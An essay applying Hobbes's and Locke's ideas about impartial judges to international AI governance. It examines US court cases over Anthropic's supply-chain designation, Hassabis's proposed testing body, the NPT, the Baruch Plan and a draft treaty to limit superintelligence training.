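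Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because states threaten to respond to an attack, and a state usually knows when it has been attacked with a nuclear weapon, though false alarms have happened. Under the AI scheme, states would threaten to respond to a project, and a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors see some of this danger and suggest that states tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use AI to help with inspections that would not expose secrets. Good inspections would reduce the number of false alarms, but each state would still judge the findings for itself.

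A state might also hold back out of fear of retaliation, as the nuclear powers have done. That would make mistaken attacks rarer, but it would also weaken the threat on which the scheme depends, because other states would find it less believable.

### Domestic courts and whom they leave out

American courts have shown that they can restrain the government in AI cases, though they sometimes disagree about whether they should. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work. The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and the challenges went to two courts.

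In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war. In August a federal court in California found the other designation unconstitutional because the government was punishing Anthropic for what it had said. In September the Washington court upheld the first designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

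Whatever the outcome of the dispute, the Pentagon had to defend its decision before independent judges, and it lost once. The rulings also show how far judges may defer to the government when it cites national security, which governments can do in most cases about frontier AI.

A Chinese company has less protection. It can sue a government agency, but China's law on administrative lawsuits excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

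Foreign governments are outside this system. The June order took Fable away from users in allied and adversary countries alike, including Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compares the damage to that done by the Snowden leaks, which revealed in 2013 that the United States had been spying on its allies. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman asked that such measures not discriminate against partners and said that Europe needed more control over its own technology. The Commission had no vote in the decision. consensusdrift, in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an essay continued at Lawfare, concludes that only Washington can agree to limit these powers. When the government began to relax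 the order, American organisations got Mythos back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners.

Anthropic and Legion both went to court because they thought the American government had been too strict. Someone in Kenya or Indonesia who thinks it has been too lenient, and that a model on sale there is dangerous, has even less chance of a hearing. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they should not review an agency's decision not to act. The voluntary framework of 2 June is an arrangement between American agencies and developers. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could complain through diplomats or ban the model at home, but a ban would not stop a criminal in a third country from using the model against its hospitals.

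## What the argument says against unequal rights to judge

A country with no say in Washington or Beijing might still want one of them to police everyone's AI, because it thinks a selfish judge is better than none. Locke expected critics to defend kings similarly, as God's remedy for human partiality, and reminded them that "Absolute Monarchs are but Men". A king may settle his subjects' quarrels with one another well enough, but in their quarrels with him he judges his own case. Locke concludes in section 90 of the *Second Treatise* that an absolute ruler remains in a state of nature with the people he rules, because they have nobody to appeal to against him.

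Locke thinks the subjects of an absolute king are worse off than people with no government. In a state of nature, nobody has to submit to another man's unjust verdict, and anyone who judges wrongly must answer for it to the rest of mankind. The king's subjects have lost the right to judge for themselves, and in a dispute with him they face an opponent with an army. In section 93 Locke admits that absolute kings provide laws and courts for disputes among their subjects, but he thinks they do so for their own profit, as a farmer does when he stops his animals from hurting each other. He compares people who accept this bargain to people who guard against polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions".

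A two-tier regime could produce the same split. If a model built in Tanzania harmed people in Kenya, American and Chinese officials might judge the dispute fairly, since neither country would have much at stake. They would be far less reliable if the model came from California or Hangzhou, where most of the important models are built.

The comparison with monarchy has limits, because Kenya keeps some of the liberty that Locke's subjects had lost. It can ban a foreign model at home and say publicly that Washington's verdict is wrong. It would lose more of that liberty under a regime that also stopped it from building its own model or punished it for refusing to accept a ruling.

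### Terms that both sides could accept

Hobbes defended absolute rulers, so he would not have accepted Locke's complaint. But he also considered the terms on which people could first make peace, and two of the laws of nature in *Of Other Laws of Nature* bear on unequal rights to judge.

Hobbes's ninth law of nature requires everyone to acknowledge others as his equals by nature. Hobbes is arguing against Aristotle, who held that the wise are naturally fit to command. He replies that all but a few fools would rather govern themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight people who distrust their own wisdom. He adds that even if Aristotle was right, people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals.

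Hobbes's tenth law follows from the ninth. When people make peace, nobody may insist on keeping a right "which he is not content should be reserved to every one of the rest". Everyone may keep some rights, such as the rights to govern their own body and to use air and water. Hobbes calls people who demand more for themselves "arrogant".

The leading AI states would find it hard to pass this test if they each kept the right to judge their own models. They would have to be content for every other state that built a frontier model to do the same, including states they distrust. They are not, since fear of what other states might build is one of their main reasons for wanting a regime. So by the tenth law, they should give up the right themselves.

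Hobbes makes one large exception, for the sovereign, who keeps every right he had before because the people who create him make their promises to each other and he promises nothing. The tenth law binds those who negotiate a peace as equals. It would bind the United States and China as parties to an AI treaty, but not if the rest of the world had submitted to them.

### Capability, permission and authority

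People who call an AI regime unequal may mean that some states can build better models than others, that only some states are allowed to build them, or that only some states may decide which models are safe. The argument from Hobbes and Locke applies differently to each.

The argument gives almost no grounds for objecting to unequal capability. Locke defines equality as a state in which "all the Power and Jurisdiction is reciprocal", and he explains in section 54 that this is compatible with differences in age, virtue and merit. The American lead in chips does not give the United States a right to judge, though it may be bad for Brazil.

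The argument is a direct objection to unequal authority to judge. A state is a party to the case when it rules on its own models, and it has a stake in the result when it rules on a competitor's. Both problems exist regardless of how many states are allowed to build models.

Unequal permission to build is harder to condemn, because it can exist without anyone judging his own case. Only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, may hold the smallpox virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. There can be good safety reasons for such a limit. If each frontier project carried an independent 1% chance of a disaster, two projects would carry a chance of about 2% and ten about 9.6%, so a country barred from building might be safer under the limit.

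Condemning unequal permission to build requires a further premise. One possibility is that whoever builds a model will in practice judge it too, because only the builder can examine it properly. Inspectors with enough access would weaken that premise. Another is the tenth law, applied to building as well as judging. Equality would then require that all states be free to build frontier models, that none be free to, or that they build them together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes the second option. Every party, including the United States and China, would promise not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the treaty includes a process for resolving disputes. States that stayed out would be denied what they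 needed to build ASI, but states that joined would give up no more than the leading powers had.

Hobbes also offers the leading states a defence of unequal permission. He recommends assigning things that people cannot share by lot, and he counts "first seizure" as a natural form of lot. A state that reached the frontier first might claim the right to stay there. That claim could justify letting a single project go ahead if a second would be too dangerous. It does little to justify keeping the finished model from everyone else, since millions of people can use it at once. First seizure also gives the winner a possession but no authority to judge disputes about it.

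Proposals to limit the building of AI often give some states more right to judge than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement to keep frontier AI from being trained in states where it is more likely to be unsafe and insecure. That is a sensible aim, but somebody has to decide which states those are. The paper treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of such a regime, and says they were meant to curb misuse "especially by non-allied states". Alliance is a poor measure of safety, even though an ally of the United States may well be more careful with AI than its enemies are, and the state applying the measure has an interest in the answer. The proposal also includes an international agency to monitor safeguards, which would help if the agency could inspect American laboratories as freely as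 foreign ones.

### Who judges the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has combined unequal permission with unequal judging for more than half a century. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, most of which promise never to acquire nuclear arms, while the nuclear-weapon states commit themselves under Article VI to pursuing disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states are the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). They qualify because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the treaty in effect adopts Hobbes's rule of first seizure.

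The two promises have different judges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether the other 186 states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report a breach to the Security Council. No inspector checks whether the five are pursuing disarmament, and each of them can veto any penalty the Council considers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states in this position can shield their allies as well as themselves.

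The parties do review the treaty together every five years, but they work by consensus, so a state can block a verdict on its own conduct. The review that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that diplomats from 130 states could not agree on an eight-page text after four weeks of debate. The nuclear powers were not the only obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* traces the final deadlock to American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme. But the association's experts blame "intransigence from the five nuclear-armed states" for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. According to IPS (2026), the last draft had already weakened much of the language on those states'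 obligations. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that Russia alone prevented agreement in 2022.

The Marshall Islands, a small country where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to have an outside court judge the nuclear powers. In 2014 it sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and of those only Britain belonged to the NPT. The judges split eight to eight on whether there had been a legal dispute with Britain when the case began. The president's casting vote ended the case, so the court never ruled on whether Britain had kept its promise to negotiate.

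India refused to join the treaty, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. Singh (1998), then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that the old regime "was discriminatory" because it ratified the weapons of the permanent five while urging everyone else to disarm. Singh said India had always wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all, and saw no reason why deterrence would work in the West but not in India. This argument is close to Hobbes's tenth law, since it holds that either everyone should give up the right or everyone should be free to keep it.

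An essay in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected this defence at the time, arguing that India was militarily safer than it had been ten years earlier and that talk of fighting nuclear apartheid was cover for taking "the inglorious path of the nuclear states". The essay may be right about India's motives, but the treaty is unequal whatever they were. The stronger objection is to India's remedy, because the tests reduced the inequality in who had the bomb without putting any state under a judge, and Pakistan carried out its own tests the same month. Hobbes treats equal terms as a condition of peace, so by his reasoning it makes little sense to pursue them in a way that makes war more likely.

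Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that using nuclear arms control as a model for AI inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. They may be right about what a treaty could achieve. But AI governance could provoke the same grievance as the nuclear regime even without copying its institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of technologically advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, which is what critics object to in the nuclear regime.

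### An American test for everyone's models

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a body to test frontier models before release. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates Wall Street brokers and is supervised by the government but funded by the industry. AI companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The rule could apply to models "no matter their country of origin", and in an emergency the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

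Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent experts would hold most of the board seats and the body would answer to the American government. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed or praised the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, but Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that he, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

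A test for the American market does not by itself break Hobbes's laws. Every government decides what companies may sell at home, and the United States would satisfy the tenth law if it were content for India or China to make Gemini pass their own tests. A test would also be more predictable than the judgment of the officials who shut down Anthropic's models in June.

However, the body's decisions would matter far outside that market. It would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and Hassabis hopes its work will become the starting point for international standards. Suppose it tested a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model that were equally helpful to a novice making a pathogen, and passed only Gemini. It could have an honest reason, since DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and could not recall them afterwards. But DeepSeek's competitors would be paying most of the body's costs,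 and the body's home government would be DeepSeek's main rival. An independent board would reduce the companies' influence, but it would not give a Chinese company much reason to trust an American body, which would still have an interest in the outcome, Hobbes's "unavoidable bribe".

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit, since the only reason Hassabis gives them is access to American customers. That may not be enough for a company that sells mainly in China or gives its model away.

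### Who says they are excluded

The South African publication TechCentral objects that the plan gives no African government a voice in a body that would decide which models reach African markets. It says that even with a smoother process, access would still be "granted, not guaranteed, by a gatekeeper in Washington". The objection is about who has the authority to judge, and the argument supports it.

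The Mail & Guardian's *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) combines that complaint with one about unequal capability. It says that Africa and Latin America together control less than 3% of the world's computing capacity. It also says that developing countries take part in bodies such as the OECD and the G7 "primarily as passive observers", while Western and Chinese bodies write standards that protect their own industries. More data centres in Africa would ease the shortage of computing power but would not change who writes the standards. The "AI colonialism" described in E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) consists mostly of low wages and environmental damage. Those may be serious injustices, but an argument about judges has little bearing on them.

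China makes the charge most prominently. In a speech in Shanghai, Xi warned of a "new historical injustice in AI" and opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* take the injustice to mean that poor countries would again supply data, resources and labour while others kept the rewards. In the autumn, China's ambassador to Washington asked the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

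The tenth law is also a problem for China. Dawn's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 member countries, but the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls the project "a structure in which Beijing sets the rules". The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reports that Chinese officials had recently held early talks about restricting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models. If China adopted such limits, it would claim a right that it criticises the United States for using.

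India's position has changed the most. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that G7 members discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models when they met in June 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the meeting that access should be "broad and inclusive", but the text on his website, PMIndia, adds that "democratic nations should have access" so that they can protect their vital systems. That would admit India and exclude China. India, which had objected in 1998 to a club that left it out, was now asking for a rule that would make it a member of one. Modi also called for common testing standards, modelled on those in civil aviation, which would be fairer than a list of trusted partners.

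Modi's point about protection has some support in Hobbes, whose fifth law condemns a man who keeps things superfluous to him and necessary to others. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital networks might be necessary to India. It is less clear whether the United States could share it without harming itself, because the same model could help an attacker.

### The defence from knowledge

Defenders of unequal judging can argue that the leading AI states know far more than anyone else. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people who understand how such models fail. Hassabis expects the tests to need revising perhaps every three months, and the standards body would at first need the laboratories' help to design them. A tribunal of well-meaning diplomats might approve a dangerous model because it did not know what to ask. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members,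 and GeekWire reports that only two are from the United States and two from China. A panel chosen purely for its understanding of frontier models would probably have different members.

This is a strong argument for letting experts from the leading states give evidence, but a weaker one for letting their governments decide. Courts routinely rely on engineers and doctors without asking them for the verdict, and Hobbes tells a judge who faces two conflicting accounts of the facts to turn to a third witness. Some of the disagreement is also about how much risk is acceptable, and an American engineer has no special knowledge of how much risk Kenyans should bear.

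The gap in knowledge also results partly from the gap in access. Britain is not one of the two leading AI states, yet its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards because Anthropic let it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, works in Montreal. If other governments outside the United States and China had the same access as Britain, more of them could learn to judge. Training enough people would take years, though, and the defence has real force until then.

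### The defence from urgency

Speed is perhaps the best reason to accept a partial judge. UN Today notes that aviation rules developed over decades, while frontier AI leaves "a few years at best", and that a binding global regime is not imminent. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could be in open models beyond any government's control. A body that the United States could set up in months might prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen while 190 governments were still negotiating.

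The strength of this defence depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2% with no judge, 1% with a partial judge that can start at once, and 0.5% with a fair judge that takes six years to create. The total chance of catastrophe over 20 years would be as follows.

| What governments do | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
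| Wait six years for the fair judge | 1 − 0.98^6 × 0.995^14 | 17.4% |
| Use the partial judge for six years, then the fair one | 1 − 0.99^6 × 0.995^14 | 12.2% |
| Keep the partial judge for all 20 years | 1 − 0.99^20 | 18.2% |

A temporary partial judge is clearly the best choice here, but a permanent one is slightly worse than waiting. With different numbers, a permanent one could be better than waiting. Anyone who defends an American body on grounds of urgency should still be willing to say when it would be replaced.

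The nuclear precedent is not encouraging. The NPT was to last 25 years, after which its parties would decide whether to renew it. When they extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting it lapse, one of their few means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

### The defence from consent and benefit

Weaker states often agree to unequal arrangements. CircleID reports that in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply chains behind AI and computer chips. Hobbes would see nothing wrong in this, because he holds that whatever is done to a man in accordance with his declared will "is no injury to him". He also thinks that fear does not make a promise invalid. Weaker states can also benefit greatly from such arrangements. The NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear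 states, and a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours do not have it either. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will attract broad support unless access is part of the bargain, much as the NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for restrictions.

Consent of this kind gives a state good reason to keep its word, but it is weaker evidence that the terms are fair. A state may accept unfair terms because the alternative is worse. ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI* predicts that American firms and the American government will decide how much access foreigners get to the most capable models, and India can do little about this except bargain. ORF Middle East advises middle powers to secure "exit options", which would make their consent better evidence that the terms are fair. Chinese open models already provide such an option for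 many ordinary business uses.

Most of the benefit also comes from limits on who may build, which do not require the leading states to judge themselves. Egypt gains from inspections of its neighbours' nuclear plants, and it would gain at least as much if somebody also judged whether the United States and Russia were disarming. A defender could answer that the leading states would never have signed on those terms. That may be true, but then unequal judging is a concession that weaker states make to get the treaty, and they have reason to negotiate for a smaller one whenever they can.

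Consent also covers only the states that have given it. The Toda Peace Institute points out that a catastrophic loss of control would affect everyone, not only the members of a coalition.

### The defence from submission

Hobbes allows for a ruler whom people did not choose as equals. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan* he describes commonwealths founded by conquest, in which the defeated promise to obey in return for their lives. He says that people who set up a sovereign by agreement do so because they fear each other, while people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror, but that the sovereign has the same rights either way. If one country gained a decisive lead in AI and the rest submitted to it, Hobbes would accept its verdicts as binding, including verdicts about its own models. The world would then have a common judge, and the tenth law would not forbid the arrangement.

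But Hobbes sets conditions that no AI power meets at present. Victory alone gives no right to rule; the defeated must promise to obey, and their duty lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Kenya has made no such promise to the United States, which does not undertake to protect Kenyan hospitals from American models. Everyone would also have to submit to a single power. If half the world submitted to the United States and half to China, the two powers would still have no common judge, so Hobbes's theory supports a world empire more than it supports a treaty that puts two states above the rest.

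Locke would reject even the empire. In his chapter on conquest, he argues that promises extorted by force do not bind, just as a robber does not come to own a house by forcing its owner to sign it over at knifepoint. Hobbes could reply that people who wait for a ruler with a legitimate claim may wait a very long time, and that a conqueror who keeps the peace is better than a war. The strength of that reply depends on whether people also need protection from the conqueror's own AI.

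## What an international AI authority would need in order to judge

States that do not want to wait for a conqueror would have to set up a judge by agreement. That judge would need a settled law, impartiality and the power to carry out a sentence, the three things that Locke says the state of nature lacks (*Second Treatise on Government*, sections 124 to 126).

Locke says that power is only "often" missing, but he doesn't qualify the other two in this way. A strong man can take his stolen horse back from a weak thief without a government's help, but a strong thief will resist, and Locke observes that such resistance frequently destroys those who attempt the punishment. An AI authority could probably count on its members to pressure Belgium, but they would be much more reluctant to punish the United States, China or any other nuclear-armed state.

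### Witnesses and judges

Hobbes's distinction between questions of fact and questions of right divides the judge's work into verification and adjudication. Verification settles questions of fact, such as how long a data centre ran its chips last month. Inspectors need access and skill to do this, but no authority over anybody. Adjudication means deciding what an agreement requires and whether the proven facts amount to a breach.

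In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes recommends a third witness for disputed facts, and that witness reports to a judge. Without a judge, inspectors would report to the two quarrelling governments, and each could accept only the parts of the report that suited it.

Inspectors also need something they can measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main treaty proposals all depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. For now, inspectors would have to visit data centres in person, and governments would worry about what else the inspectors saw there.

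### What governments and the UN have proposed

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* describes the panel's task as providing independent scientific assessments and reporting every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that the panel would give the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel released a brief in September on AI safety and the loss of human control.

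The panel studies AI in general, but Hobbes's question of fact is about a particular act, and the panel has no inspectors to find out what happened in a given data centre. Its reports could help a judge as a medical textbook helps a court decide how somebody died, but someone would still have to investigate the case itself.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models reach certain capability levels. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General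 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The proposed institution would go some way towards providing a settled law and reliable witnesses, but it would convene states rather than rule on their disputes. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, adds that Japan and India were also missing, but notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

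In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could already use existing laws to hold developers liable. He may well be right about companies that sell openly in Europe and America. But European and American courts could do little about a secret project in a third country, or about one run by their own governments.

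At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent, credible oversight", in the words of The Brussels Times. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would contain, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Although this sounds like the beginning of a judge, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Guterres as asking governments only to "begin discussions".

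The more modest parts of the plan may be the most useful. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres wants countries to make their assessments comparable and use common terms. Shared tests would not end honest disagreement about a model, but governments would know better what they disagreed about. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything.

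Speakers at Bridgetown also suggested ways to enforce rules without armies. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers should make an emergency cut-off switch a condition of purchasing a foreign model. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of his call on AI security before entering markets. These conditions would constrain companies that want to sell something, but they would not stop a government from training a model in secret for its own use.

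### A law with numbers in it

The draft treaty of 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further than these calls. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

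Scher and his colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a numerical limit partly because it leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous model". Speed limits work the same way: drivers can dispute whether 60 kilometres an hour was reckless, but if the limit is 50, an accuser has to prove only the speed. Under the draft, states would also have to assume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the developers' intent.

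A fixed number becomes out of date, however. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what once took 10^24, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100. The draft would slow this decline by restricting research. It would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately, though a change would need the governing council's approval to last more than 30 days. This power is probably necessary, but a law that one official can change immediately is less settled than Locke wanted.

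Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define an "enforcement breaking point" at which a policy stops working because dangerous training needs so little computing power. Many more people could then break the rules. A limit low enough to be safe might eventually apply to computers in ordinary offices, which would be too many for any inspectorate to visit.

### Who would rule under the draft treaty

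The draft gives its Executive Council the final say. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. It would approve inspections of suspected sites, appoint the head of the technical body and decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

If a council of Washington and Beijing needed both votes to act, Beijing could block an inspection when Washington accused it of hiding a data centre. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, and Washington could do the same if Beijing accused it. The council would therefore be more a forum for negotiation than a court, at least when one of its members was accused.

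The draft compensates for this with several kinds of witness. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers could report secret training and receive asylum abroad. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors for any inspection that went ahead. American and Chinese officials are not neutral, but a report signed by both sides would be hard to dispute, since they have opposite reasons to distort it. If they disagreed, there would be no third witness of the kind Hobbes recommends.

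The draft also lets the parties enforce it themselves. A state with "credible evidence" that another was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions, which could include cyberattacks, seizing chips or destroying data centres. These should be a last resort and in proportion to the threat, and the state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

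The council would then review whether the attack had been justified. But if China had bombed an American data centre, the council could condemn the attack only with China's vote. The draft's commentary concedes that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. The treaty would give the United States and China a clear law and better evidence, but each would still judge its own case and enforce its own judgment, as in the state of nature. The treaty would do more to settle a dispute between two smaller states, because the council would have authority over both.

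The four proposals differ as follows.

| Proposal | Who finds facts | Who rules | Who can block | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts, on general questions of science | Nobody | No ruling to block | Nobody |
| Call for Control | Independent evaluators, perhaps with help from a new institution | Nobody; the institution would convene states | Any state that declines to take part | Each state at home |
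| Bridgetown framework | Independent evaluators, not yet named | Each state at home | Any state that declines to take part | Each state at home |
| Draft treaty | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The United States or China | The parties themselves, if necessary by force |

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority over nuclear energy, a judge that the United States could not have vetoed. The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," so the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto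 over punishments for breaking the rules.

Baruch took the idea of international ownership from a report by a committee under Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They concluded that inspection alone would not work. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to keep working out whether each plant was for electricity or bombs. If the authority alone could run them, any national plant would be a breach, and finding one would be enough to raise the alarm. The draft AI treaty's rule on unauthorised training uses the same idea.

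By Locke's test, the Baruch Plan was more complete than anything governments now propose for AI. It had a law, a judge independent of any single state and at least the promise of punishment. But Baruch never really explained how anyone could punish a great power without a war. For this reason, Acheson thought the veto provision would achieve little except a Soviet refusal.

The order of events was as contentious as the veto. The United States, which had about nine bombs at the time, offered to stop making more and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working properly. The Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign inspectors and foreign control of its uranium while the Americans still had the bomb, and in practice the Americans would have decided when the system was working well enough to give up their bombs.

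Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban nuclear weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto because it expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in any authority. It also objected that foreign officials could interfere throughout its economy.

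Each country wanted to be judge in its own case, the Soviet Union on whether it should be punished and the United States on when it should disarm. Hobbes's rule on arbitrators gives some support to Soviet fears of a hostile majority, but a veto is a poor remedy because it protects the guilty as well as the innocent. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

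Stalin already had a bomb programme and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it, so the failure doesn't prove that the terms were wrong. An AI agreement could at least avoid the dispute about who should disarm first. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, whereas the United States and China both have advanced models and could make concessions at the same time. Proving that they had done so would be harder. An inspector can watch a government dismantle nine bombs, but the weights of a large model fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a government could keep a copy anywhere.

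### Voting in one's own dispute

Two decades before Baruch, an international court had considered whether the parties to a dispute may vote on it. After the First World War, Turkey and Britain, which governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate, both claimed the province of Mosul. In the Treaty of Lausanne they agreed to refer the frontier to the League's Council if they could not settle it themselves, but they later disagreed about what that agreement meant. The Press' *Mosul Frontier* (1925) lists the questions the Council sent to the Permanent Court of International Justice, including whether the Council could give a binding award, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether Turkey and Britain could vote.

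The Court held that the Council's decision would bind both countries, as Time reported. The decision also had to be unanimous. Turkey and Britain could vote, but their votes did not count toward unanimity. The Court cited the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". Neither party could therefore block the decision, but any other member of the Council could.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* treats the case as a warning to courts about mixing law with politics. The commentary's second part calls the Court's use of the maxim the "ultimate absurdity" of its decision. It objects that the Court justified a binding ruling with a League rule about recommendations, which states were free to ignore. The objection is serious because a state that agrees to a judge should know beforehand what powers the judge will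 have. Discounting the parties' votes also did not make the Council neutral, since Britain was one of its leading members and Turkey did not belong to the League.

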